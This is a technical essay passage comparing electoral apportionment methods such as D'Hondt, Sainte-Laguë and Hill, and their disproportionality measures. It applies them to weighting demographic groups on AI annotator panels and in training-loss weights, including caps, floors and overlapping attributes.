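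Huntington had a good argument for Hill's method. As Gallagher reports, he objected that Sainte-Laguë's method makes people's shares of a representative nearly equal only in absolute terms. The numbers 100 and 105 are further apart than 2 and 3, but 5 per cent is a smaller inequality than 50 per cent. When inequality is measured in percentages, Hill's method equalises both seats per person and people per seat, so it doesn't matter which ratio one uses.

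The drawback of Hill's method is that its first divisor, like Adams's, is zero, so every group must get a seat before any group gets a second. This suits US states, since the constitution guarantees each of them a representative. But with five seats and target shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, Hill's and Adams's methods give the three small groups a majority, while Sainte-Laguë's and D'Hondt's give all five seats to the largest group. For a panel with many tiny groups, the choice between Hill's and Sainte-Laguë's squared measures can matter more than the choice between Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt.

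### Why square the errors?

Because the criterion squares each person's error, one person with an error of 1 counts as much as a hundred people with errors of 0.1. Kestelman, writing about a different index based on squares, finds it unclear why anyone should magnify large deviations and shrink small ones.

Sainte-Laguë's own argument doesn't show that errors should be squared. In his two series of 1,000 measurements, the sum of squares is 1,000 for the series with many small errors and 8 for the series with two larger ones. But the sums of the plain errors, ignoring their signs, are 1,000 and 4, which also favour the second series. The example is a reason to count everyone, but not to square the errors. Gauss's authority doesn't help much either, because a missing seat isn't a measurement error. Pólya (1919) remarked that long research had supplied good if not decisive reasons to use least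 squares for errors of observation, whereas the question of which allocation has the smallest errors is indeterminate.

A better argument for squaring the errors comes from the study of inequality. Without squares, the average error per person is $\sum|s-v|$, which is twice the commonly used Loosemore–Hanby index. Gallagher proves that Hamilton's method minimises it. This index stays the same if some weight moves from a group with a ratio of 1.5 to a group with a ratio of 1.1, provided both ratios stay above 1. Economists usually require a measure of inequality to fall when a richer person gives to a poorer one (Dalton's transfer principle), and the Sainte-Laguë index does fall in this case. Kestelman is not persuaded, because the total over-representation is unchanged. That is a fair reply if we want to measure how much weight has gone to the wrong groups, but a poor one if we want to measure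 how unequal people are.

Relative entropy, $\sum s \ln(s/v)$, also has this property. *The Census and the Second Law* (Charman, 2017) proposes minimising it, and economists know it as the Theil index of inequality. When errors are small it is about half the Sainte-Laguë index. In the example above it is 0.035 for 3–1–1 and 0.163 for 4–1–0. Charman reports that on US census data this method tends to give results similar to Sainte-Laguë's and Hill's, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter less than using a curved measure.

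Critics of least squares usually object that it gives extreme errors too much weight. Physicists often discard an extreme reading, assuming that somebody made a mistake. Sainte-Laguë replied in a footnote that this doesn't carry over to elections, because nobody has the right to neglect a category of voters on any pretext. His argument would apply equally well to a developer who wanted to dismiss an unusual group of annotators as noise.

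### Exclusion and very small groups

The index squares each person's error, so a person with double their fair say (+1) adds as much to it as a person with no say (−1), although many people would consider exclusion worse. As a result, giving a seat to a group due less than half a seat increases that group's contribution to the index, because each member's error goes from −1 to more than +1.

A group's error can't fall below −1, but it has no upper limit. Excluding a tiny group therefore adds little to the index, while including it can add a lot. With target shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, giving every seat to the largest group produces an index of 0.031, against 11.2 for Hill's allocation. A developer who believes that giving a group no say is worse than giving it double its share needs to add a guaranteed minimum or use another rule.

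Dividing by $v$ counts each person once, although it may look like favouritism towards small groups. Gallagher compares a party that wins 55 per cent of the seats with 50.1 per cent of the votes and a party that wins 5 per cent of the seats with 0.1 per cent of the votes. Each party's seat share exceeds its vote share by 4.9 percentage points. The large party adds 0.005 to the index and the small one adds 2.4, because the small party's surplus is shared among far fewer people, each of whom ends up with fifty times an equal say.

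The index is very sensitive to errors in small targets. If a group has one of 20 seats, it adds 0.16 to the index when its target share is 1 per cent and 0.045 when its target share is 2 per cent. A survey could easily be wrong by one percentage point. If the target is zero, the index is infinite or undefined. Hanretty gives the example of a Taiwanese party that won two seats in 2012 without standing in the list vote from which analysts usually calculate the index. Annotator groups could also have targets of zero. Sana and colleagues took their targets from US adults but drew many panel members from elsewhere. Had they included country of residence among their groups, people living abroad would have had a target of zero, making the index useless.

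### Gallagher's case for the index

Gallagher judged the Sainte-Laguë index "probably the soundest" measure in theory and recommended it as the standard measure. It covers every party, measures relative differences, and is free of the paradoxes of Hamilton's method. He calculated six indices for 82 elections in 23 countries between 1979 and 1989. The Sainte-Laguë index correlated at 0.97 with the Loosemore–Hanby index, while the largest representation ratio correlated at only about 0.5 with either.

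One tiny Italian party, the Val d'Aosta Union, explains part of the gap. In 1983 its share of the seats, 0.159 per cent, was about 2.1 times its share of the votes, which made that election the most disproportional of all 82 by the largest-ratio measure. The party adds only about 0.0009 to the Sainte-Laguë index, which averaged 0.030 for Italy's elections in that period. This is a strong reason to prefer the Sainte-Laguë index to the largest ratio when auditing a large pool of annotators with many small groups.

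Gallagher had reservations about the index because it has no upper limit, which makes a value hard to interpret on its own, and because small parties without seats often contribute the most to it. Kestelman calls it unsuitable for measuring total disproportion, partly because it exceeds 100 per cent whenever a single seat goes to a candidate with less than half the vote. Democratic Audit's *Was the 2015 election the most disproportional ever?* defends the index, arguing that it captures people's intuitions better than the more familiar indices.

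None of this proves that Sainte-Laguë's method is more proportional than D'Hondt's. Gallagher warned that each method minimises its own measure of disproportion, so scoring the methods by one of those measures largely decides the result in advance. Medzihorsky makes the same point about critics who found Britain's European elections less proportional under D'Hondt's method than they would have been under Sainte-Laguë's. Their finding is true by Sainte-Laguë's concept of disproportion, but which concept to adopt is a normative question.

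After the 1990 census, Massachusetts sued the US government because the state would have gained a seat under Webster's method, which is the same as Sainte-Laguë's. According to *A New Perspective on Impartial and Unbiased Apportionment* (2022), the Census Bureau mathematician Laurence Ernst answered that for every criterion by which Webster's method was the least biased, there was another by which Hill's was. The government continued to use Hill's method.

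## What each rule does to large groups, small groups and the way groups are drawn

Each rule scores best on its own criterion, so comparing their scores can't show which is better. It is more useful to look at a panel on which they disagree widely and see which groups gain and which lose. Suppose a developer has ten seats to fill from five groups, one meant to have 70 per cent of the say and four meant to have between 7.4 and 7.6 per cent each.

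| Group | Target share | Exact due | D'Hondt seats | D'Hondt ratio | Sainte-Laguë seats | Sainte-Laguë ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 7.00 | 9 | 1.29 | 6 | 0.86 |
| B | 7.6% | 0.76 | 1 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| C | 7.5% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| D | 7.5% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| E | 7.4% | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.35 |

The largest ratio is 1.32 on D'Hondt's panel and 1.35 on Sainte-Laguë's, so D'Hondt's panel, 9–1–0–0–0, is slightly better by the D'Hondt criterion. The squared index is 0.289 for D'Hondt's panel, six times the 0.048 for Sainte-Laguë's. Most of the 0.289 comes from C, D and E, which have no seats despite a combined 22.4 per cent of the target say.

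Both methods multiply each group's exact share of the ten seats by a common factor, chosen so that the rounded results add up to ten. D'Hondt rounds down. Without scaling, that fills only seven seats, all of them A's, so the factor has to rise. Group B reaches a whole seat when the factor is 1.32, and by then A has risen from 7 to 9.2. Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives eleven seats without scaling, so the factor has to fall until A drops below 6.5 and loses a seat. The small groups are still well above one half at that point, so they keep their seats.

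D'Hondt disadvantages groups as small as the small ones in this example. By the formulas in Pukelsheim, with five groups and ten seats, a group needs more than 7.1 per cent to have any chance of a seat under D'Hondt and is certain of one only above 9.1 per cent. Under Sainte-Laguë, the figures are 4.3 and 5.9 per cent.

*Sequential Apportionment from Stationary Divisor Methods* (2025) suggests viewing such differences in terms of when groups receive their seats. The four small groups get their first seats as the tenth to thirteenth of the panel under D'Hondt's method, and as the sixth to ninth under Sainte-Laguë's. Both methods give 9–1–1–1–1 with thirteen seats. Ten is a poor place to stop, because D'Hondt's method then gives 9–1–0–0–0 and Sainte-Laguë's gives 6–1–1–1–1.

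### The floor guarantee

Group A is due exactly seven seats, but Sainte-Laguë's method gives it six. D'Hondt's method would give it at least seven, because it always gives a group at least its exact due rounded down. This property is known as lower quota and is called the floor guarantee here. D'Hondt's method multiplies every group's exact due by a common factor and rounds down, with the factor chosen so that the results add up to the number of seats. The exact dues already add up to that number, and rounding down can only lower the total, so the factor must be at least 1. Each group's scaled due is therefore at least its exact due, and this remains true after both are rounded down.

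No other divisor method has this property. Brill, Gölz and colleagues (2019) note in *Approval-Based Apportionment* that D'Hondt is the only standard method that both keeps to the floor and never takes a seat from a group when the panel grows. Balinski and Young show in *The Jefferson Method of Apportionment* that it is the only method with these two properties and a third, consistency. Consistency means, roughly, that only the sizes and seats of two groups determine which of them has the better claim to the next seat.

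D'Hondt's method guarantees no seats to a group due less than one, because that group's share rounds down to zero. The guarantee also does not cover several groups combined. Groups B, C, D and E are jointly due three seats but get one, even though each receives its guaranteed minimum.

D'Hondt's method has no matching upper limit, so a group can get more than its due rounded up. Group A is due exactly seven and gets nine. Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic bias of some election methods*, calculated how often this happens on large panels. With three groups and every combination of shares equally likely, it happens to some group about 8 per cent of the time. It happens to a group three times the average size half the time. His formulas imply that, among five groups, one with 70 per cent of the target gets more than its due rounded up at about 70 per cent of panel sizes.

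By the same formulas, Sainte-Laguë's method would put such a group below its floor on only about 1 per cent of panel sizes. Janson puts the chance of breaking either bound at 0.09 per cent for each of the two large parties in Sweden's 2010 parliament, which both had about 30 per cent of the votes. The example is therefore unusual for Sainte-Laguë's method but fairly typical of D'Hondt's.

A developer who wants both bounds can use the quota method, which Balinski and Young devised and Brill and colleagues describe. It works like D'Hondt's method, except that a group can win the $j$-th seat only if it has fewer seats than its exact due on a panel of $j$. On the ten-seat panel, this keeps A from winning the fourth, seventh and tenth seats, and the result is 7–1–1–1–0. (C and D tie for the seventh seat, and the one that loses the tie gets the tenth.) Hamilton's method gives the same panel. The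 panel's largest ratio is 1.33 and its index is 0.098. It falls between the other two panels on both criteria, so it is best on neither, though many people would probably pick it by eye.

Any rule that always keeps to both bounds will sometimes take a seat from a group whose share has grown and give it to one whose share has shrunk. Divisor methods never do this. A developer who uses a rule that keeps to both bounds, and updates the target shares after each census, might have to explain such a transfer.

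### Average gains and losses by size

One panel can't show whether a rule generally favours large groups, so the usual measure is seat bias, the average difference between the seats a group receives and its exact proportional share. With three groups, D'Hondt's method gives the largest group 5/12 of a seat too many on average, the middle one 1/12 too few and the smallest 1/3 too few. Pólya found these figures in 1918. Schuster, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2003), in *Seat biases of apportionment methods for proportional representation*, derived exact formulas for the bias at each number of seats. With ten seats, Sainte-Laguë's method has biases of about 0.03 of a seat or less.

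Janson gives a simple explanation. Rounding down costs each group half a seat on average, whatever its size. With $m$ groups, that leaves $m/2$ seats to hand back, and raising the common factor hands them back in proportion to target shares. The average net gain of group $i$ is therefore

$$\frac{m v_i}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\,(m v_i - 1).$$

Under D'Hondt, a group of exactly average size, $1/m$, gets its proportional share on average. A very small group loses about half a seat, however many other groups there are. Sainte-Laguë rounds to the nearest whole number, which on average neither adds nor removes seats, so there is no loss to redistribute and the bias is zero for groups of every size.

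How much a group gains or loses under D'Hondt's method depends on its size relative to the average group. As Janson points out, two small parties lose about the same amount, even if one is much larger than the other. Sainte-Laguë calculated that the larger of two parties gains 0.193 of a seat on average, but he seems to have wrongly thought that this held for any two parties among several.

Under D'Hondt, splitting everyone else into finer categories benefits the largest group without changing its share. A group with half of the target gains, on average, a quarter of a seat over its proportional share if there are three groups, and two seats if there are ten.

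The biases are small in absolute terms, but a small group has few seats to lose. If all combinations of three shares are equally likely, the largest group averages 61 per cent, the middle one 28 and the smallest 11, close to the 60, 28 and 12 per cent of the earlier example. On a panel of ten, the largest group gains about 7 per cent of the seats it is due on average, and the smallest loses 30 per cent.

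These averages assume that shares of 98, 1 and 1 per cent are as likely as 34, 33 and 33. That is a strange assumption for annotators, because a developer's target shares come from a census or a list of users and hardly change. Janson avoids it by holding the shares fixed and varying the number of seats, and gets the same formula. Schuster and colleagues also checked their results against 49 seat allocations in Bavaria and 143 in the Swiss canton of Solothurn, and report excellent agreement.

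It is less clear how well the formulas hold for small panels. Pukelsheim considers them valid once there are at least twice as many seats as groups. Boratyn, Słomczyński and Stolicki (2025), in *Seat Allocation and Seat Bias under the Jefferson–D’Hondt Method*, warn that formulas for a single district are of limited use with 3 to 20 seats. The two views can be reconciled because Pukelsheim's formula is for the average largest or smallest party over all possible results, while the warning concerns predictions for a party with a particular share. For one small panel, a developer should calculate the allocation directly.

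D'Hondt's method favours larger parties. In a million simulated allocations, *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (2019) found that it gave the smallest party more seats per vote than the largest in only 11.9 per cent of cases. An unbiased method would do so in half.

Using many small panels doesn't make the bias go away. Boratyn and colleagues prove that when D'Hondt's method fills many districts with an average of $n$ seats each, a party's overall share of the seats is approximately

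$$v_i\left(1 + \frac{m}{2n}\right) - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

The result holds only if vote shares vary between districts, and it doesn't cover parties too small to win seats. Suppose a developer fills a separate ten-seat panel for each of many regions, with three groups whose shares vary around 60, 28 and 12 per cent. Under D'Hondt, the groups would get about 64, 27 and 9 per cent of all the seats. The smallest group would get about a quarter fewer seats than its proportional share, and adding more regions wouldn't reduce that shortfall.

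### Merging and splitting groups

Suppose the four small groups in the ten-seat example are religions, and the developer's form replaces their four boxes with one labelled "other religion". That box has 30 per cent of the target, and both methods now give it three of the ten seats. Merging therefore raises the four groups' total from one seat under D'Hondt's method and lowers it from four under Sainte-Laguë's, even though nobody's opinion or target share has changed.

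Two general results in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) explain this. Under either method, merging two groups changes their joint total by at most one seat. Combining the four groups here takes three mergers. If B joins C, D joins E and the two pairs then merge, the four groups' joint total goes from 1 to 1, 2 and then 3 seats under D'Hondt's method, and from 4 to 3, 3 and then 3 under Sainte-Laguë's. Under D'Hondt's method, a merger never lowers the joint total, and no other divisor method combines this property with the floor guarantee.

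Sainte-Laguë wrote that his own method "favors neither groupings nor schisms", though Balinski and Young note that he gave no proof. Janson's calculations support the claim on average. When two groups with shares $v_i$ and $v_j$ merge, they gain an average of $\tfrac12(1 - v_i - v_j)$ of a seat under D'Hondt's method and zero under Sainte-Laguë's. Particular mergers can still gain or lose seats under Sainte-Laguë's method. The next table keeps A at 70 per cent and divides the other 30 per cent into equal groups, which together are always due three seats.

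| Number of equal groups | Share of each | Joint seats, D'Hondt | Joint seats, Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 6% | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 5% | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.3% | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.75% | 0 | 1 |

Under D'Hondt, splitting the 30 per cent into smaller groups can only lose them seats, and they have none on the panel if split into five or more. Under Sainte-Laguë, splitting them into four or five groups gains them a seat, but splitting them further loses that seat and then others. Under either rule, a developer could get the outcome they wanted by choosing the categories.

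Splitting can also reduce the majority's seats. If the developer divides A into ten regional groups of 7 per cent each, the total for A's people falls from nine seats to six under D'Hondt and stays at six under Sainte-Laguë.

In elections, parties choose whether to merge, and the usual argument for D'Hondt's method is based on that choice. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* lists among the reasons for its use that it encourages large parties and coalitions, which supposedly brings stability. Annotator groups don't merge or split to win seats. Most of them aren't organisations, and whoever wrote the questionnaire set their boundaries. The incentive to merge or split groups therefore acts on the developer, or on outsiders who lobby the developer for or against a separate category.

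Groups can be merged for the count and still be represented separately. In some countries parties can register an alliance, or apparentement, which receives seats as one party and then divides them among its members. Pukelsheim describes a similar arrangement in Germany's 2014 European election, where the Christian Democrats won 29 seats and then divided them among separate lists for 15 states. If the developer links B, C, D and E in this way, the alliance gets three seats, and either method then gives one each to B, C and D. The panel is 7–1–1–1–0 again. But somebody still has to decide which groups belong together, and under D'Hondt's method that decision can move two seats out of ten.

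Balinski and Young conclude that politicians should debate the properties of methods and let the conclusions determine the numbers, rather than choose the numbers directly. This is good advice for annotator panels only if the developer also fixes the categories in advance. Otherwise the developer can still influence the numbers by changing how the questionnaire divides annotators into groups.

### Majorities that appear and disappear

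A small bias can matter a lot when it carries a group past half of the seats. Suppose three groups have 45, 28 and 27 per cent of the target and the panel has five seats. D'Hondt gives them 3, 1 and 1 seats, while Sainte-Laguë gives them 2, 2 and 1. Under D'Hondt, the largest group has a manufactured majority, meaning that it holds more than half of the seats with less than half of the target.

The two allocations score similarly on both criteria. The largest ratio is 1.33 under 3–1–1 and 1.43 under 2–2–1, and the squared indices are 0.091 and 0.075. But if the panel decides by majority vote, 3–1–1 lets the largest group win every vote on which its members agree. Under 2–2–1, any two groups can outvote the third, so when each group votes together, the smallest group's one seat is as useful as the largest group's two. A reward model fitted to the panel's choices behaves similarly for a single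 pair of responses, because it gives the higher score to the response with more than half of the weight behind it.

Sainte-Laguë's method can make the opposite mistake. With target shares of 52, 17, 16 and 15 per cent and five seats, it allocates the seats 2–1–1–1, so a group with a majority of the target gets a minority of the panel. D'Hondt's method allocates them 3–1–1–0. Pukelsheim shows that, in the family of methods that includes D'Hondt's, Sainte-Laguë's and Adams's, only D'Hondt's guarantees a majority group a majority of the seats when the number of seats is odd. When the number is even, no such guarantee is possible, since a group with 50.1 per cent may get exactly half the seats.

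Sainte-Laguë's method can also produce manufactured majorities. If one group has 46 per cent and six others have 9 per cent each, Sainte-Laguë's method gives the large group three seats out of five, and D'Hondt's gives it all five.

### The best case for D'Hondt on an annotator panel

The case for D'Hondt starts from the premise that a group has a right to at least the whole number of seats in its proportional share. Balinski and Young call this a very strong claim in equity. A group due exactly seven seats out of ten has a fair complaint if it gets six, because its share needed no rounding. But the premise protects groups in proportion to how many whole seats they are due, so a group due three-quarters of a seat gets no protection. On the ten-seat panel, D'Hondt also gives A an eighth and a ninth seat, which aren't needed to protect its seventh. The quota method guarantees each group its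 whole seats without doing that.

Next comes the premise that nobody should gain seats by being subdivided. Without it, an advocate for some group could ask the developer to split the group in two and end up with more seats for the same people. D'Hondt's method removes that temptation, but it does so by rewarding the opposite move. A developer who wanted to keep small groups off the panel could list them separately and point out, truthfully, that the form recognises each of them. This seems to me​ 

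the likelier abuse, because it is the developer who writes the form.

The last premise is that a majority of the people should have a majority of the panel. D'Hondt guarantees this when the number of seats is odd. The guarantee matters if the panel settles questions by vote, since a panel that regularly overrules most of the target population is hard to call representative. But D'Hondt can also give a majority of the seats to a group with 45 per cent of the people. A developer who wants seat majorities to match population majorities would do better to check the panel for this directly, or to add a rule for the rare case in which a majority group falls short. Pukelsheim describes such rules in electoral law, including one that adds seats until the majority party has its majority.

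*A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* notes that bias is generally less of a concern for parties than for states, because favouring large parties can help to form governments and discourage splits. Stable government is probably the most important reason for favouring large parties in parliaments. It doesn't apply to an annotator panel, which forms no government, so in this respect the panel's groups are more like states.

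### The best case for Sainte-Laguë on an annotator panel

Sainte-Laguë's strongest premise is that a group's size should not, on average, give it more or fewer seats than its share warrants. A developer who fills many panels with varying shares can then say that rounding to whole seats does not disadvantage small groups overall. But a developer who fills one panel and uses it for a year gets only one result. If the target shares and the number of seats stay the same the next year, the result will too, and a group that was one seat short will be one seat short again.

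A second premise is that a group's first seat is worth more than another group's seventh. One person from a small religion may notice that a response misdescribes its customs when six people from the majority all miss it. If A drops from seven seats to six, it loses a seventh of its say, but if C loses its only seat, it has no say at all. The premise is attractive, but Sainte-Laguë's method only partly follows it. When the 30 per cent consists of eight groups, seven of them have no seat.

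Guaranteeing every group a seat, however small the group, would bring back the result seen under Adams's and Hill's methods, where three groups with a combined 3 per cent of the people held a majority of a five-seat panel. A developer who guarantees seats must therefore also set a minimum group size.

The remaining premise is that the rule should favour neither broad nor narrow categories. This suits annotator groups, because there is rarely one correct way to divide people by religion or region. Again, this neutrality holds only on average. A developer who can see the shares before drawing the categories can still find the division into four or five groups that wins the extra seat.

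How much the choice of rule matters depends on how the developer uses the panel's judgements. If the ten people vote and only the winner goes into the training data, panels split 9–1–0–0–0 and 6–1–1–1–1 produce the same data whenever A's members agree, because A has a majority on both. The three extra members from small groups change the result only when A's members disagree, or when the developer records how many people preferred each response or reads their reasons.

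## Fractional weights: when the two criteria agree and when they do not

D'Hondt's and Sainte-Laguë's methods produce different panels because seats come in whole numbers. Loss weights can take any fraction, so there is nothing to round. (Rounding returns wherever training needs whole people, as on a panel.)

### Why both criteria lead to the target shares

The representation ratio of group $i$ is $r_i = s_i/v_i$. The average of these ratios, weighted by target share, is always 1 because $\sum_i v_i r_i = \sum_i s_i = 1$. The largest ratio is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if every ratio is 1. The Sainte-Laguë index, $\sum_i v_i (r_i - 1)^2$, is never negative, and it equals 0 only if every ratio is 1. Both criteria therefore reach their minimum only at $s = v$.

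The proof holds only if every target share is above zero, every group has at least one annotator in the pool, and the weights are under no other restriction. Under those conditions, Adams's, Hill's and Hamilton's criteria also lead to the target shares, so the developer does not have to choose between rules.

A weight stored to four decimal places is still a whole number of seats out of 10,000. If one of three groups has 60 per cent of the target, D'Hondt's method would, by Janson's formula, give it an average of 0.4 of a seat too many, or 0.004 of a percentage point.

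Merging or splitting groups no longer wins or loses them anything. Four religions with a joint target of 30 per cent get 30 per cent whether the form lists them separately or as "other religion", and everyone else gets 70 per cent either way. The weights of individual annotators can still change, however. Suppose a pool of 1,000 annotators has 800 from group A, 150 from B and 50 from C, and the targets are 60, 28 and 12 per cent. Each annotator's weight, relative to an average of 1, is the group's allocated share divided by its pool share:

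| Group | Target share | Pool share | Weight per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.87 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2.40 |

If the developer merges B and C, their 200 annotators have a joint target of 40 per cent and a weight of 2 each. The weights in A do not change, but C's 50 annotators now hold 10 per cent of the total weight instead of 12. Merging groups leaves every individual weight unchanged only if the groups were equally under-recruited, or if the developer still weights them separately within the new category.

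### Caps and floors

A developer may not want to set the weights freely. Fifty people are a thin basis for 12 per cent of the say, so the developer might cap C at 10 per cent. (The caps here are fixed before training. Methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group the model serves worst have a different aim.)

Let $u_i$ be the cap on group $i$, and suppose the caps add up to more than 1. Under the D'Hondt criterion, if no ratio may exceed $t$, group $i$ can receive at most $t v_i$ and at most $u_i$. The groups together can then receive at most $\sum_i \min(u_i, t v_i)$. The best $t$ is the smallest one for which this sum reaches 1, and at that point there is no slack, so every group must receive exactly

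$$s_i = \min(u_i,\; t v_i).$$

For the Sainte-Laguë criterion, the sum $\sum_i s_i^2/v_i$ changes at a rate of $2 s_i/v_i$ as group $i$'s share changes. Moving a small amount of weight from one group to another therefore lowers the sum whenever the group losing weight has the higher ratio $s_i/v_i$. No such move is possible at the minimum, so all groups below their caps must have the same ratio, and no capped group can have a higher one. This is the same formula, and since the shares must add up to 1, it gives the same allocation.

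With C capped at 10 per cent, A and B divide the other 90 per cent in the proportion 60 to 28, which gives them 61.4 and 28.6 per cent. Both have a ratio of 1.02. Hamilton's criterion, which measures each group's error in percentage points, gives a different result even here. It adds one percentage point to both A and B, for 61 and 29 per cent, although A has more than twice as many people as B.

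Floors cause more trouble because they can leave the D'Hondt criterion without a single answer. Suppose the developer guarantees C at least 20 per cent. C's ratio is then at least 1.67, so the maximum cannot be lower than that, however the remaining weight is split between A and B. The D'Hondt criterion accepts any split in which neither A's ratio nor B's exceeds 1.67, so B could get anything from nothing to 46.7 per cent. The Sainte-Laguë criterion still gives one answer, in which each group receives the larger of its floor and a common multiple of its target share. Here A receives 54.5 per cent, B 25.5 and C 20.

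The obvious fix is to break ties by the next-largest ratio, then the one after that, and so on. A and B always share 80 per cent, so the larger of their ratios is smallest when both equal 0.91, which gives the Sainte-Laguë allocation again. Adams's criterion, which makes the smallest ratio as large as possible, has the opposite weakness. It determines every share when there are floors, but when there are caps it can leave some shares undetermined unless the corresponding tie-break is added.

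### Fujishige's theorem

The agreement holds for much more elaborate limits. Frank and Murota (2022), in *Decreasing Minimization on Base-Polyhedra*, trace the general result to the mathematician Satoru Fujishige, who published it in 1980. Suppose there is a limit $b(Z)$ on the combined weight of every set $Z$ of groups, and the limits satisfy

$$b(X) + b(Y) \;\ge\; b(X \cap Y) + b(X \cup Y).$$

This condition, called submodularity, means that adding a group to a set raises the limit by no more than adding it to any smaller set contained in the first. The allocations that respect all the limits and use up the whole weight form a base polyhedron. Fujishige proved that exactly one of these allocations makes the largest ratio as small as possible, then the second-largest, and so on, and that the same allocation is the only one to minimise $\sum_i s_i^2/v_i$. The D'Hondt criterion with its tie-breaks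 and the Sainte-Laguë criterion therefore always agree on a base polyhedron. Frank and Murota add that making the smallest ratio as large as possible, then the second-smallest, and so on, leads to the same allocation, so Adams's criterion also gives this result.

Many ordinary rules produce a submodular function, though developers are unlikely to write one down. *On a reduction for a class of resource allocation problems* (Schoot Uiterkamp, Gerards and Hurink, 2020) lists the common cases. A developer can set a cap and a floor for each group and for sets of groups, as long as any two of those sets either don't overlap or one contains the other. Limits on countries and their continents meet this condition.

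Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues also prove that the choice of curve makes no difference. Take any convex function $f$, meaning one whose slope never falls, and measure disproportion by

$$\sum_i v_i\, f\!\left(\frac{s_i}{v_i}\right).$$

Sainte-Laguë's index uses $f(r) = (r-1)^2$, relative entropy uses $r \ln r$, and Hill's criterion uses $(r-1)^2/r$. The same allocation minimises all three. To see why, consider again moving a sliver of weight from one group to another. This changes the sum in proportion to the difference between the slopes of $f$ at the two groups' ratios. Because $f$ is convex, its slope is never lower at the higher ratio, so moving weight to the group with the higher ratio never reduces the sum. Hamilton's criterion doesn't have this form, which is why it gave a different allocation under the cap.

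According to *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018), Fujishige's paper did not prove this much. Murota (1988), in *Note on the Universal Bases of a Pair of Polymatroids*, proved a version for smooth functions in which both the targets and the allocation may vary within limits. This version helps a developer whose surveys give only a range for each target share. The criteria still agree on which possible targets and allocation are closest to each other.

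The theorem fails for whole numbers. Frank and Murota's counterexample amounts to two seats for groups with target shares of two-thirds and one-third. Both possible panels of interest, 2–0 and 1–1, have a largest ratio of 1.5. The second-largest ratio is 0 for 2–0 and 0.75 for 1–1, so the D'Hondt criterion with tie-breaks selects 2–0, while the Sainte-Laguë criterion selects 1–1. (Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues state their result for whole numbers too, but the five-seat panel for 60, 28 and 12 per cent contradicts it. The panel 3–1–1 minimises the sum with squares, yet 4–1–0 has the smaller sum with tenth powers.)

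It can also fail for fractional weights if the permitted shares have a gap. *Symmetric separable convex resource allocation problems with structured disjoint interval bound constraints* (2023) gives a counterexample in which each share must be either zero or at least some minimum. A developer might adopt such a rule to avoid relying on a handful of annotators. Suppose the minimum for one small group with target share $v$ is 10 per cent, and the other groups divide the rest in proportion to their targets. Excluding the group gives the others a ratio of $1/(1-v)$, and including it gives it a ratio of $0.1/v$. The D'Hondt criterion chooses the option with the smaller of these ratios, so it excludes the group when $v$ is below 9.1 per cent. The squared index is $v/(1-v)$ without the group and $(0.1-v)^2/(v(1-v))$ with it, so the Sainte-Laguë criterion excludes the group only when $v$ is below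 5 per cent. Between 5 and 9.1 per cent the two rules disagree, and D'Hondt's leaves out the small group, as it does on panels.

### When attributes overlap

So far each annotator has belonged to one group. In practice, developers set targets for several attributes at once, such as age, religion and place of residence, so each annotator belongs to several groups. Sana and colleagues used seven attributes and had population figures for each separately, but not for combinations such as divorced Catholics under 30.

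If some set of weights meets every target on every attribute, all the ratios are 1 and the criteria agree. They can disagree when the pool makes that impossible. Suppose the targets are 70 per cent old, 30 per cent young, 50 per cent rural and 50 per cent urban, and the pool contains no old rural annotators. Let $x$ be the share of the weight held by old annotators, all of whom are urban, and $y$ the share held by rural annotators, all of whom are young. Meeting the targets requires $x = 0.7$ and $y = 0.5$, but $x + y$ can't exceed 1.

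Start with the D'Hondt criterion. Young annotators hold $1-x$, which is a ratio of $(1-x)/0.3$. Urban annotators hold at least $x$, which is a ratio of at least $x/0.5$. As $x$ rises, the first ratio falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

$$\frac{1-x}{0.3} = \frac{x}{0.5} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = 0.625.$$

Both ratios are then 1.25. Reaching this value requires $y = 0.375$, so there is only one solution.

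For the Sainte-Laguë criterion, add up the squared index over both attributes. The errors for old and young are equal and opposite, as are those for rural and urban, so the total is

$$(x-0.7)^2\left(\frac{1}{0.7}+\frac{1}{0.3}\right) + (y-0.5)^2\left(\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.5}\right).$$

Raising either $x$ or $y$ towards its target lowers this sum, so the best solution uses all the weight available and $y = 1 - x$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

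$$\frac{x-0.7}{0.21} + 4(x-0.5) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{14}{23} \approx 0.609.$$

| Group | Target share | D'Hondt share | D'Hondt ratio | Sainte-Laguë share | Sainte-Laguë ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.89 | 0.609 | 0.87 |
| Young | 0.30 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.391 | 1.30 |
| Rural | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.391 | 0.78 |
| Urban | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.609 | 1.22 |

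Fujishige's theorem doesn't apply because the limits cross. The weights of the old and the young must add up to 1, and the weights of the old and the rural can't add up to more than 1. The old belong to both sets, and neither set contains the other. Frank and Murota point out that the agreement between the two criteria can break down when an allocation has to satisfy two systems of limits at once, even if either system alone would preserve it. Tie-breaks don't help here because there are no ties.

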